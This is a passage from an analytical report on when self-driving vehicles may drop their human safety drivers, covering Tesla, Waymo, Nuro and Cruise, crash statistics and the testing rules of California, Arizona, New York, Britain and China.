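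On 3 September, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the Cybercab met federal vehicle standards. On 9 October, it began evaluating a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether this included supervised driving. Until Tesla reports supervised and unsupervised miles separately, the total is little help in judging how the cars perform without supervision.

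### Are Tesla owners untrained safety drivers?

Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to car owners, who must supervise it. If FSD is an autonomous prototype, as the "Level 2 loophole" argument implies, the car owners who use it are unpaid test drivers.

The comparison is fair with respect to the task, since owners also have to notice silent failures. With a steering wheel and pedals, they are better equipped to intervene than a monitor in the passenger seat. But they lack a safety driver's training and restricted hours, and warning them about the system's limits may not be enough, as in Gothenburg.

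Tesla, for its part, tells buyers that they must supervise FSD, and buyers choose when to use it and remain responsible for the driving. This is a better answer to the complaint about the owner's consent than to the one about everyone else's. If the person at the wheel misses a failure, a pedestrian faces the same danger whether that person is a customer or an employee.

Tesla defends its driver assistance partly with crash statistics. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot engaged and one per 963,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, according to Gioino. These figures share a limitation with the monitored record in Austin, because they measure the software and an attentive human together. Owners also choose where to engage Autopilot, often on highways.

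Motorhead counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which an airbag deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Without data on how mileage changed, we can't conclude from this that the software became more dangerous. In some cases, the car obviously failed to stop. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on.

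A driver can cause a crash even when the software is engaged. In Texas, a Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Professional safety drivers can make similar mistakes, but their employers can train them to take over safely and remove those who cannot.

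NHTSA has focused on how the software behaves. In October 2025 it opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, after reports of cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* puts the initial total at 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The agency also said it would examine how FSD handles railroad crossings, the same kind of hazard that had required a monitor's help in Austin. It could seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. In July 2026 it was also investigating the fatal Texas crash, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). A recall could force Tesla to change the software, but would not by itself require owners to have a safety driver's training.

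## Where the law requires a human in the vehicle

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while the states license drivers and control the use of their roads. No federal rule covers when a self-driving test car needs a safety driver, so the requirement varies by state. For example, a person monitoring the car from the passenger seat, as Tesla has had in Texas, would not count as a test driver in California.

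### California's three permits

A company in California first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and only then applies for *deployment*, which means operating outside a test programme. Each step needs its own permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing permits, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the deployment permit. The table gives the main requirements for vehicles meant to run without a driver.

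| Permit | Miles needed first (cars) | Miles needed first (heavy trucks) | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None | None | Tests in controlled conditions; $5 million of insurance or equivalent; named and trained test drivers; a description of the safety case |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver | Data from the supervised tests; a link to remote staff; a plan for police and fire crews |
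| Deployment | A further 50,000 without one | A further 500,000 without one | Data from the earlier tests; proof of insurance; a vehicle that cannot drive itself outside its operational design domain |

Vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph need only 10,000 miles of testing at each step. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles for each step in other states if they give California the same data. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the company may not charge them.

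The rules cover any vehicle "designed with the goal" of driving itself at Level 3 or above, so a prototype is not exempt just because it has a supervisor on board. The DMV does not have to accept the company's own label and may classify the vehicle based on demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage. This narrows the "Level 2 loophole", although officials still have to judge what a company intends to build.

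### What a test driver must be able to do

A test driver in California must be in a position to drive, supervise the vehicle and its surroundings, and be able to take over immediately. The California DMV says it specified these tasks after publishing its first draft in April 2025, to emphasise how much safety depends on the driver in early testing.

Each driver must have held a licence for three years and have an almost clean record, with no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must enrol its drivers in a state programme that notifies employers when a driving record changes, and must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies.

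The training course must include time at the wheel with an experienced driver, who teaches what the system can and cannot do, and practice in recovering from dangerous situations. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system, but the rule does not specify whether a more mature system calls for less training or more. Waymo's fatigue researchers disagree with earlier guidance on this point. Companies send the DMV an outline of the course, but the state sets no minimum hours or passing score.

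California regulates test drivers' attention much less closely than their driving skill. Its rules for car test drivers set no shift limit and don't require breaks, a second crew member, or a camera facing the driver. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue, but the section on test drivers has no such requirement. Truck test drivers must take drug and alcohol tests and obey the normal limits on truckers' hours, though regulators wrote those limits for people who are steering.

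A company could address the safety driver's attention in its safety case, which has to cover how it manages safety during testing. However, the DMV defines a safety case as an argument that the *driving system* poses no unreasonable risk. Koopman and Osyk argued that the more useful claim during supervised testing is that the car and its driver are safe together. Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have told a regulator about its training and phone ban without revealing how rarely managers enforced the ban.

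### What companies must report

Since late August 2026, companies have had to send the DMV monthly reports on:

- every takeover by a test driver in response to a system failure, with the time, the place and a description in plain language
- miles driven in autonomous mode, with separate totals for supervised and driverless testing
- hard braking on faster roads, including what the system thought it was braking for
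- driverless vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane until someone drives or retrieves them

Companies must also submit the full crash reports they send to NHTSA, and keep the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision for three years. Separate mileage totals allow the DMV to compare a company's crash rate with and without safety drivers.

The DMV originally planned to expand disengagement reporting, but adopted reports of system failures instead after developers collectively opposed the plan. A company must report a failure even if its simulations suggest that nothing bad would have happened, so it cannot use a favourable model to lower the count. A misjudgement might count as a failure even when nothing has malfunctioned, since the reporting categories include the actions of other road users, but the DMV will probably have to clarify this.

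None of the reports covers how often safety drivers looked away, fell asleep or missed a mistake. The DMV could ask about a particular incident, but it does not routinely collect the figures that would show whether supervision was getting worse as the software improved.

### How much 50,000 miles can prove

California is the only state that sets a minimum test mileage, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The firm also cites research estimating that self-driving vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

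Testing a car for 50,000 miles can establish little about its safety. Templeton estimates that human drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which works out to an average of 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would average 0.5, and still have about a 60 percent chance of finishing without a crash. Dangerous failures are more common than crashes, but even 50,000 miles without any would give 95 percent confidence only that they happen less than once every 17,000 miles or so.

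The minimum is better seen as a way to screen out companies that have barely tested. Companies must test throughout the design domain in which they want to remove the driver, and will meet many of its ordinary difficulties as they do. A company that has driven only on quiet suburban streets cannot use those miles to go driverless downtown.

The decision therefore depends mostly on how the DMV judges the data and the safety case. The DMV may consult outside experts, ask for more information, and refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. But companies submit a description of their evidence rather than all of it, and the DMV says the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. Working from a description makes it harder for a reviewer to notice a badly designed test.

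### When the driver has to come back

A company with a driverless testing permit has to bring safety drivers back when it wants to expand. It needs at least 25,000 supervised miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, before it can apply to run driverless tests in a new area, at different hours, on a new type of road, with another model of vehicle, or at speeds more than 15 mph above its current maximum. This makes sense because a system that is mature in one place may not be in another, but the rule does not cover ordinary software updates.

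The DMV can also order a company to put a test driver back in its vehicles. It may do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and it lifts the restriction once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. If regulators could only suspend testing, they might hesitate to halt a whole fleet over a moderate fault. Restoring the driver lets the company keep testing, but it relies on people who may not have done the job for months.

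### Arizona before and after Tempe

In August 2015, Arizona Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving vehicles. A company that tested with a licensed person at the wheel needed ordinary registration and insurance but no special permit. It did not have to tell the state how it trained or monitored that person.

Arizona Governor Doug Ducey's second order on self-driving vehicles, issued on 1 March 2018, dealt mainly with vehicles that had nobody aboard. Before operating one, a company had to state in writing that the vehicle could obey traffic laws and bring itself to a safe stop if its self-driving system failed. Tests with a person aboard needed no such statement. Uber was running tests of this less regulated kind when one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg 17 days after the order.

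The order treated having a person in the vehicle as a sufficient safeguard, but in Tempe it clearly was not. Stricter requirements for empty vehicles are reasonable, since nobody inside can correct a mistake. But a supervised prototype may be much less mature than a vehicle that its developer is willing to run empty, and so may need more scrutiny.

### The NTSB's recommendations and their fate

After investigating the crash, the NTSB (2019) made five recommendations to government bodies and the association that represents state motor-vehicle departments. It cannot require recipients to follow its recommendations.

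| Recipient | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require anyone testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | NHTSA declined in March 2020 |
| NHTSA | Evaluate each assessment, including how the company monitors its operators' attention | NHTSA declined in March 2020 |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators | A 2021 state law on self-driving vehicles did not require one |
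| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | The 2021 law did not create one |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of Arizona's measures | Its guidelines advise states to use test permits, but do not bind them |

NHTSA (2020) replied that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety. It called voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

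The lack of consensus was a fair reason not to grade the reports strictly, but a weaker reason not to collect them, because comparing many companies' plans is one way to find out which precautions work. Even without an agreed measure of software safety, an official could have asked whether anyone reviewed the cabin video.

The voluntary scheme was also a poor substitute for a rule on keeping test drivers attentive. NHTSA's guidance lists 12 elements for a self-assessment, from cybersecurity to crashworthiness. None specifically covers test drivers' attention, although a company could discuss it under the element on how people interact with the vehicle. NHTSA made crash reports compulsory in 2021, but companies file them after the harm that the NTSB wanted them to plan to prevent.

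California's current rules come closer to what the NTSB wanted. A company must apply for and receive the state's approval before it tests, and the state may consult experts. The rules still do not explicitly require a plan to address operator inattention, which the NTSB had identified as central to the crash.

### New York, Britain and China

New York's 2017 testing law requires a licensed person in the vehicle and gives companies no way to test without one. It also requires $5 million of insurance and supervision by the state police, which the company pays for. New York City issues its own permit to companies that have already tested elsewhere and requires a trained person at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside the city, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

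Police supervision makes testing more expensive but does little about driver inattention, the weakness that the Tempe crash exposed. An officer in an escort car can see whether the test vehicle is driving badly, but can hardly tell whether its safety driver is watching a television show.

Britain has long allowed companies to test self-driving vehicles with the human supervisor outside the vehicle. The government's code of practice for trials requires a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The code is guidance, but existing traffic law applies to every trial.

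The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will let the transport secretary authorise vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that small taxi- and bus-like services could start from spring 2026 with no safety driver. These services need a permit, and taxi-like ones also need the local licensing authority's consent.

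In China, national rules issued in 2021 let a company begin trials with passengers or goods after 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of testing in the intended area, if it broke no traffic laws and caused no crashes during that testing. Trained safety staff stay aboard at first, and city authorities decide how companies may remove them. In Beijing's test zone, companies moved them from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back, and finally out of the car.

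China's national transport guidelines from December 2023 allow fully automated taxis to rely on remote staff if the city government consents and there is at least one remote staff member for every three vehicles. Taxis with less capable systems must still carry a staff member. Beijing's own regulations for Level 3 and above took effect in April 2025 and introduced annual inspections of self-driving vehicles, according to *Beijing introduces new regulations to promote autonomous driving* (James, 2025).

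Moving the safety officer seat by seat is less cautious than it seems, because the first move removes the most protection. It usually leaves the officer unable to steer, as with Tesla's monitors in Austin. The later moves remove less protection, since a person in the back seat could already do little. Staff in either seat can still report what they saw and help passengers.

### Laws that would keep a human aboard

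The rules described so far treat the safety driver as part of testing or leave open what comes after. Some legislators and unions want to require a human in the vehicle even after testing ends. Automotive Fleet reported that the California DMV's draft rules of December 2015 would have required a human driver at all times and banned vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The DMV dropped this approach the following year.

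The main dispute is now about trucks. AB 316, a 2023 California bill, would have required a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, whether they were testing or carrying goods or passengers. The DMV would have had to report on the vehicles' safety and effect on employment by 2029, or five years after testing began if that was later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that the DMV already had the authority it needed.

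In 2024, legislators passed a similar bill, AB 2286, backed by the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers. The DMV announced its own plans for driverless trucks a day later. The union's president, Sean O'Brien, said the plans threatened "good jobs and public safety", Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Newsom vetoed AB 2286 too.

AB 33, a later bill in the California Legislature, would require an operator in self-driving vehicles that deliver to homes and businesses. Similar requirements have been proposed for robotaxis. In 2025, Boston city councillors, with Teamsters support, proposed requiring a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles in the city.

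The DMV's 2026 rules allowed heavy self-driving trucks on California's roads for the first time. On 5 August the union's Californian branch sued to have the rules repealed. Days later, the developers Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test such trucks in the state, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

Teamsters California (2026) argues that the dangers of robotaxis are greater with self-driving trucks, which can weigh 16 times as much and travel at highway speeds. At the same speed, a vehicle that weighs 16 times as much carries 16 times the energy into a crash. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before removing the driver, and California requires ten times the mileage for trucks.

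It is a weaker reason to keep an operator permanently. The simulator studies suggest that people who supervise reliable automation are likely to become drowsy on long, monotonous highways. The operator would therefore be least dependable where a mistake would do the most harm. Even so, an operator who caught only half of a mature system's rare failures would make the truck safer, unless needless takeovers caused as many crashes as the operator prevented. An operator could also deal with a burst tyre or an unexpected road closure.

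Legislators must decide whether the remaining benefit of a human operator is worth the wages, and whether the money would prevent more injuries if a company spent it on better sensors or remote staff. Nobody has measured how many failures a permanent operator would catch, so they can't settle either question with data.

The union also calls self-driving trucks an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's estimate that the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work. According to the lawsuit, the DMV claimed that the rules would eliminate no jobs, and used a shortened procedure for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year.

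These estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Heavy trucks must complete at least a million test miles before deployment, half of them with a safety driver aboard, so few truckers would probably lose their jobs in the first year. The union is worried about what happens once the trucks are common. The state could be right about the first year but have told the public very little about the most important consequences.

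The employment argument for requiring a human operator does not depend on whether driverless trucks are dangerous. If they proved far safer than human truckers, the safety case for an operator would largely disappear, but truckers would still lose their work. Evidence of job losses also does not show that a truck needs supervision. AB 316 would have had the state report on both safety and employment, which is sensible as long as legislators say which would justify keeping the rule. If the aim is to protect truckers' incomes, legislators could also consider retraining, or payments funded by the companies that replace truckers.

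Developers and their allies argue that requiring a permanent operator would remove most of the reason to automate a truck, because the company would pay for both the technology and a person. They say the DMV should decide when the evidence is good enough, and that strict laws drive testing to other states. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* notes that California had already lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. Kodiak's Daniel Goff welcomed the new permit system for combining innovation with transparency and strong state oversight.

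The cost argument explains why developers oppose the bills, but it does not show that the trucks are safe without an operator. The argument for leaving the decision to the DMV is more persuasive, because a regulator can respond to evidence faster than a legislature can, though it depends on the quality of the DMV's review. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the union's new course "obstructionist", but criticizing the union's motive for suing does not answer the claim that the state skipped a required study.

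A new governor or a new federal law could change the rules before the lawsuit is decided. Xavier Becerra, a candidate for governor in 2026, promised to reverse the truck rules if elected. In Congress, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturers have developed a safety case, according to Sidley. Depending on its final wording, the act might override both a permanent-operator rule and parts of California's permit system.

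### What allows the person to leave

| Place | What allows a company to remove the person | Who can refuse beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The company's own decision, once it has filed a written statement and a plan for dealing with police | Nobody, if the paperwork is complete |
| California | A permit, after a minimum mileage and a review of the data and safety case | The DMV |
| New York | A change in the testing law | The legislature |
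| Britain | Under the trial code, a remote operator; under the 2024 Act, a permit or authorisation | The transport secretary, and the local licensing authority for taxi-like services |
| China | Staged approvals, after testing without a violation or a crash the company caused | City authorities |

California's threshold of 50,000 miles is about 80 times China's 1,000 kilometres, but it can lead directly to an empty car, while China's opens the way to trials with staff still aboard. Neither distance is long enough to show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver, but officials can check both easily.

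A regulator can consider much more, such as the severity of failures and the difficulty of the roads, but relies on information that the company selects and describes. Arizona leaves the judgement to the company, which knows its system best and has the most to gain from removing the driver early. If the company is wrong, the state can step in only after the vehicles are on the road.

Even in California, the company chooses when to apply. The DMV can reject an application that comes too soon, but a company that has driven millions of miles will have had to decide what counts as ready long before any official sees its application.

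## Deciding when to take the safety driver out

Waymo removes its safety drivers one city at a time, usually in the same sequence. Staff first drive the cars by hand, then supervise while the ADS drives. Later they ride as passengers with nobody at the wheel, and after that Waymo opens the cars to the public.

In London, Waymo staff drove tens of thousands of miles manually, and the company used the cars' recordings to train its software in a simulated version of the city. On 14 April 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that the ADS had begun driving there with trained specialists behind the wheel. At that point the company still aimed to open a driverless service in London before the end of the year.

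Several American cities were further along. On 8 July, Waymo (2026) said that driverless rides for employees would soon begin in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By 14 October, anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could book a ride. According to Waymo, it was still admitting riders gradually in Las Vegas on 21 October, within a service area of 24 square miles.

The employee stage tests how the service handles tasks that a person in the front seat used to do, such as reassuring a passenger when the car stops for no obvious reason. Employees can also report problems in detail and have agreed to take part, but their consent does not cover people outside the car.

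### Why a new vehicle starts again

Waymo also goes back to supervised testing when it adopts a new vehicle model. In July 2026 it began running the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist aboard, while its existing models were carrying the public without one.

The software may be largely the same in a new model, but the car carries out its commands differently. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) explains that in the Lucid Gravity, the driving system requests a rate of deceleration and the vehicle divides the braking between its electric motors and its hydraulic brakes. If another model took a tenth of a second longer to respond to the same request, it would travel two metres further at 45 mph before it began to slow. The sensors also sit at different heights and angles on a new body, which changes the blind spots.

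A change of trim matters much less in deciding when to take the safety driver out. In October 2026 Waymo introduced a version of its Ojai robotaxi with a silver finish and a new interior, and expected it to carry riders within weeks.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, set out the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a system is ready. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the car industry's standard definition of safety, and it means that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not zero. Each approval covers one combination of hardware, software, vehicle and use.

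The last column of the table is simplified. "Measured" means that Waymo compares a result with a target, "judged" means that experts weigh the evidence, and "process" means that staff have completed a task rigorously enough.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and the remedies for them | Process |
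| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Judged |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement | Process |
| Collision avoidance | Emergencies caused by other road users, compared with a model of an attentive driver | Measured |
| Predicted collisions | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Measured |
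| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and strandings | Measured |
| Traffic rules | Test scores and rates of violations, plus a review of selected cases | Measured |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judged |
| High-severity risk | Whether tests cover the situations most likely to injure someone badly, and how the car performs in them | Both measured and judged |
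| Conservative severity | The worst plausible harm from each known bug | Judged |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time | Process |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the power to suspend them | Process |

The twelve include neither a count of disengagements nor a minimum number of supervised miles. Safety drivers still contribute a great deal to the evidence, because the predicted collision rate combines real crashes with simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The predicted rate therefore has the same weakness as Waymo's Phoenix study, which depended on assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

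Before a launch in new conditions, Waymo also checks whether its tests suit those conditions. Kusano and colleagues describe a report on collision avoidance covering how the new operational design domain differs from earlier ones, and which scenarios engineers have carried over or created for it. A high score on the earlier scenarios would be poor evidence about a city with trams, for example, if none of those scenarios included trams.

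### Who decides

Three groups inside Waymo take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the results and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves the targets and decides whether to release the system.

The board also decides how to release the system. It can cap the fleet's mileage, exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce a new version in stages, or allow more driving in one city than in another. These limits reduce the harm a wrong decision could do.

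No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues call the final assessment a "qualitative aggregation", and no criterion automatically overrides the rest, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. There is a good case for leaving room for judgement, because a car could beat human drivers on average crash rates and still behave dangerously near cyclists, and a total score might hide that. But this also lets a committee explain away a bad result when a launch date is close.

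Waymo reduces this danger by setting its targets before each evaluation begins. It also has separate staff who challenge the method and its justification. However, those staff are Waymo employees, and the 2025 paper does not include the targets. Outsiders can check that the company considered cyclists, but not how well the car had to perform around them or whether it met that target.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a summary for the public, says this is the first time a developer of self-driving vehicles has disclosed so much about its safety process. Even if that is right, Waymo is still assessing its own safety. The publication is most useful to regulators, who can now ask for the target and the result under each of the twelve headings.

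### Why mileage is slow proof

A simpler test would be to drive the vehicle until its record is enough to show that it is safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long that would take.

Suppose that failures happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

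To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs enough miles to bring this probability down to 5 percent:

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars' death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Less severe harms are far more common, so testing for them takes many fewer miles.

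| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, which allows none. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

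Supervised miles are weaker evidence still, because the software keeps changing and a clean record reflects the safety driver as well as the car.

Waymo wrote in its application to run driverless cars that it had driven 5 million miles on public roads before it introduced them in metropolitan Phoenix. Five million miles without a death would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the death rate was less than about 55 times the human rate. Waymo must therefore have based its decision in Phoenix on other evidence. Any developer that removes its drivers today also has to rely on other evidence, because the only practical way to collect hundreds of millions of miles is to run a large driverless fleet.

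### What Waymo's driverless miles show

Waymo now has such a fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
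| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Chance cannot explain that gap. An unsuitable benchmark could explain part of it, because Waymo chose the comparison and human drivers do not report every minor injury. But to explain all of it, the benchmark would have to be too high by a factor of more than five.

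The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. In April, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, while driving a little over 4 million miles a week. If the same benchmark applies to the whole record, human drivers would have had roughly 64 such crashes over 270 million miles, compared with about three for Waymo's cars. With so few crashes, the true reduction might be nearer 86 percent than 95, which would still be a large improvement.

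Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, and at the national rate for human drivers, only about three would be expected over that distance. The calculation for a record with no deaths doesn't apply, because Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes that other people caused. In San Francisco in January 2025, for instance, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but Waymo will need hundreds of millions more miles before it can say much about deaths alone.

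The record is good evidence that Waymo was right to remove its drivers in those five cities. It is weaker evidence for doing so in a new city or with a new vehicle, which starts with no driverless miles of its own. It also doesn't cover dangerous behaviour that happened to injure nobody, such as driving past stopped school buses. Other companies cannot use it to justify removing their own drivers.

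### Nuro, Uber and Lucid remove their drivers

On 24 November 2026, Nuro, Uber and the carmaker Lucid announced that they had begun testing Lucid Gravity robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody at the wheel. They had prepared in much the same order as Waymo.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | The first test cars arrive, and staff drive them by hand |
| December 2025 | Supervised testing begins |
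| April 2026 | Uber employees start taking rides with a safety driver aboard |
| May 2026 | California permits driverless testing |
| November 2026 | Driverless testing begins in four cities |
| First quarter of 2027 | Planned opening to the public |

Insurance Journal (2025) reported the manual driving, and PhocusWire (2026) reported the start of supervised tests. Kothari, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, says those tests began in January instead, and InsideEVs dates the driverless permit to April. On either set of dates, the supervised period lasted 10 or 11 months. During that period, Nuro also ran the cars without a driver on its closed course in Las Vegas. Faisal reports that these closed-course tests covered encounters with pedestrians and road users who failed to give way, and that Nuro also ran large-scale simulations.

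Nuro's permit allows driverless tests in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, by day or night, at up to 45 mph, according to Electrek. Nuro waited about six months after receiving it, then began only in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. The law therefore did not determine when the tests began. California's minimum of 50,000 supervised miles is very unlikely to have delayed a fleet of more than 100 cars, which would need only about 500 miles each.

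Uber employees will be the first to ride without a driver. The companies have moved the service's public opening from 2026 to early 2027. Houston, where the cars still have safety drivers, is due to follow later in 2027. The delay is mildly reassuring, since a company that prioritizes its launch date would not normally miss it, but it may have had nothing to do with safety.

Kothari reports that the cars in Nuro's driverless tests have upgraded hardware and software compared with those in the earlier phase. Upgrades should make the cars better, but the more Nuro changed, the less its year of supervised driving shows about the cars that now run empty. Nuro could address this by publishing how many supervised miles the upgraded version had driven and what went wrong in them.

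### What takes the driver's place

A safety driver does several jobs, and no single replacement covers all of them. The most urgent is to brake or steer when the ADS makes a mistake it has not detected. Nothing takes over this job when the driver leaves, so the ADS must make such mistakes rarely enough that the job is no longer needed.

When the ADS detects a problem, such as a failed sensor or rain too heavy for its design domain, it has to bring the car to a safe stop. It chooses a place to stop, which may be a side street, the shoulder or, if the fault is severe, the lane it is already in. To get there, the car needs backup brakes, steering, power and computing in case the main ones have failed.

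In its criterion on impeded progress, Waymo distinguishes between *stops*, from which the car can recover, and *strandings*, after which somebody has to fetch it. Waymo sets target rates for both and pays particular attention to places near fast traffic, delays for other vehicles, and crashes that a badly placed car might cause.

Remote assistance can resolve many cases where the car is safe but stuck. If a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, for example, the car can send video to a remote assistant, who confirms what the gesture means, and the ADS then does the driving. According to Nuro's guide to the Gravity for emergency services, a remote assistant monitors the vehicle when it has no safety operator aboard. The assistant may notice a problem, but delayed video and long hours at a screen make them a poor last defence against a collision.

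The number of assistants also matters. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time, and Cruise said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If one assistant served 20 cars that each needed help 3 percent of the time, the assistant would be busy less than half the time, but two or more cars would need help at once about 12 percent of the time. If ten assistants shared 200 such cars, more than ten cars would need help at once only about 4 percent of the time.

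This arithmetic assumes that cars need help independently of one another. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. A safety driver in each car would have driven it through the junction. Remote staff cost less because many cars share them, but for the same reason they can run short when every car has the same problem.

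### Cruise and the stop that went wrong

In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars injured a woman in San Francisco while trying to reach a safe place to stop. A human driver had hit her as she crossed a street and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and came to a halt. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

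A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, but a person who had just seen a woman disappear under the front of the car would almost certainly have kept it still. Engineers had designed the car to pull out of traffic after a crash, which is usually sensible, but its software could not recognize why this crash was different.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise had not initially told them about the dragging. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. It later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

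Cruise then restarted almost from the beginning. Its staff began driving by hand in Phoenix in April 2024 and supervising the ADS there in May. The company never resumed a driverless service. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the cost and time of expansion and growing competition. The crash was therefore the reason for the return to supervised driving but only part of the reason for the closure, although losing a year to Waymo must have weakened Cruise's position.

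Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles before the crash, enough to learn a lot about minor collisions but not to learn how the car would behave in every unusual crash. The case also shows that a regulator can rely on a company's own evidence only as long as it trusts the company to report what went wrong.

### Aurora and the observer in the front seat

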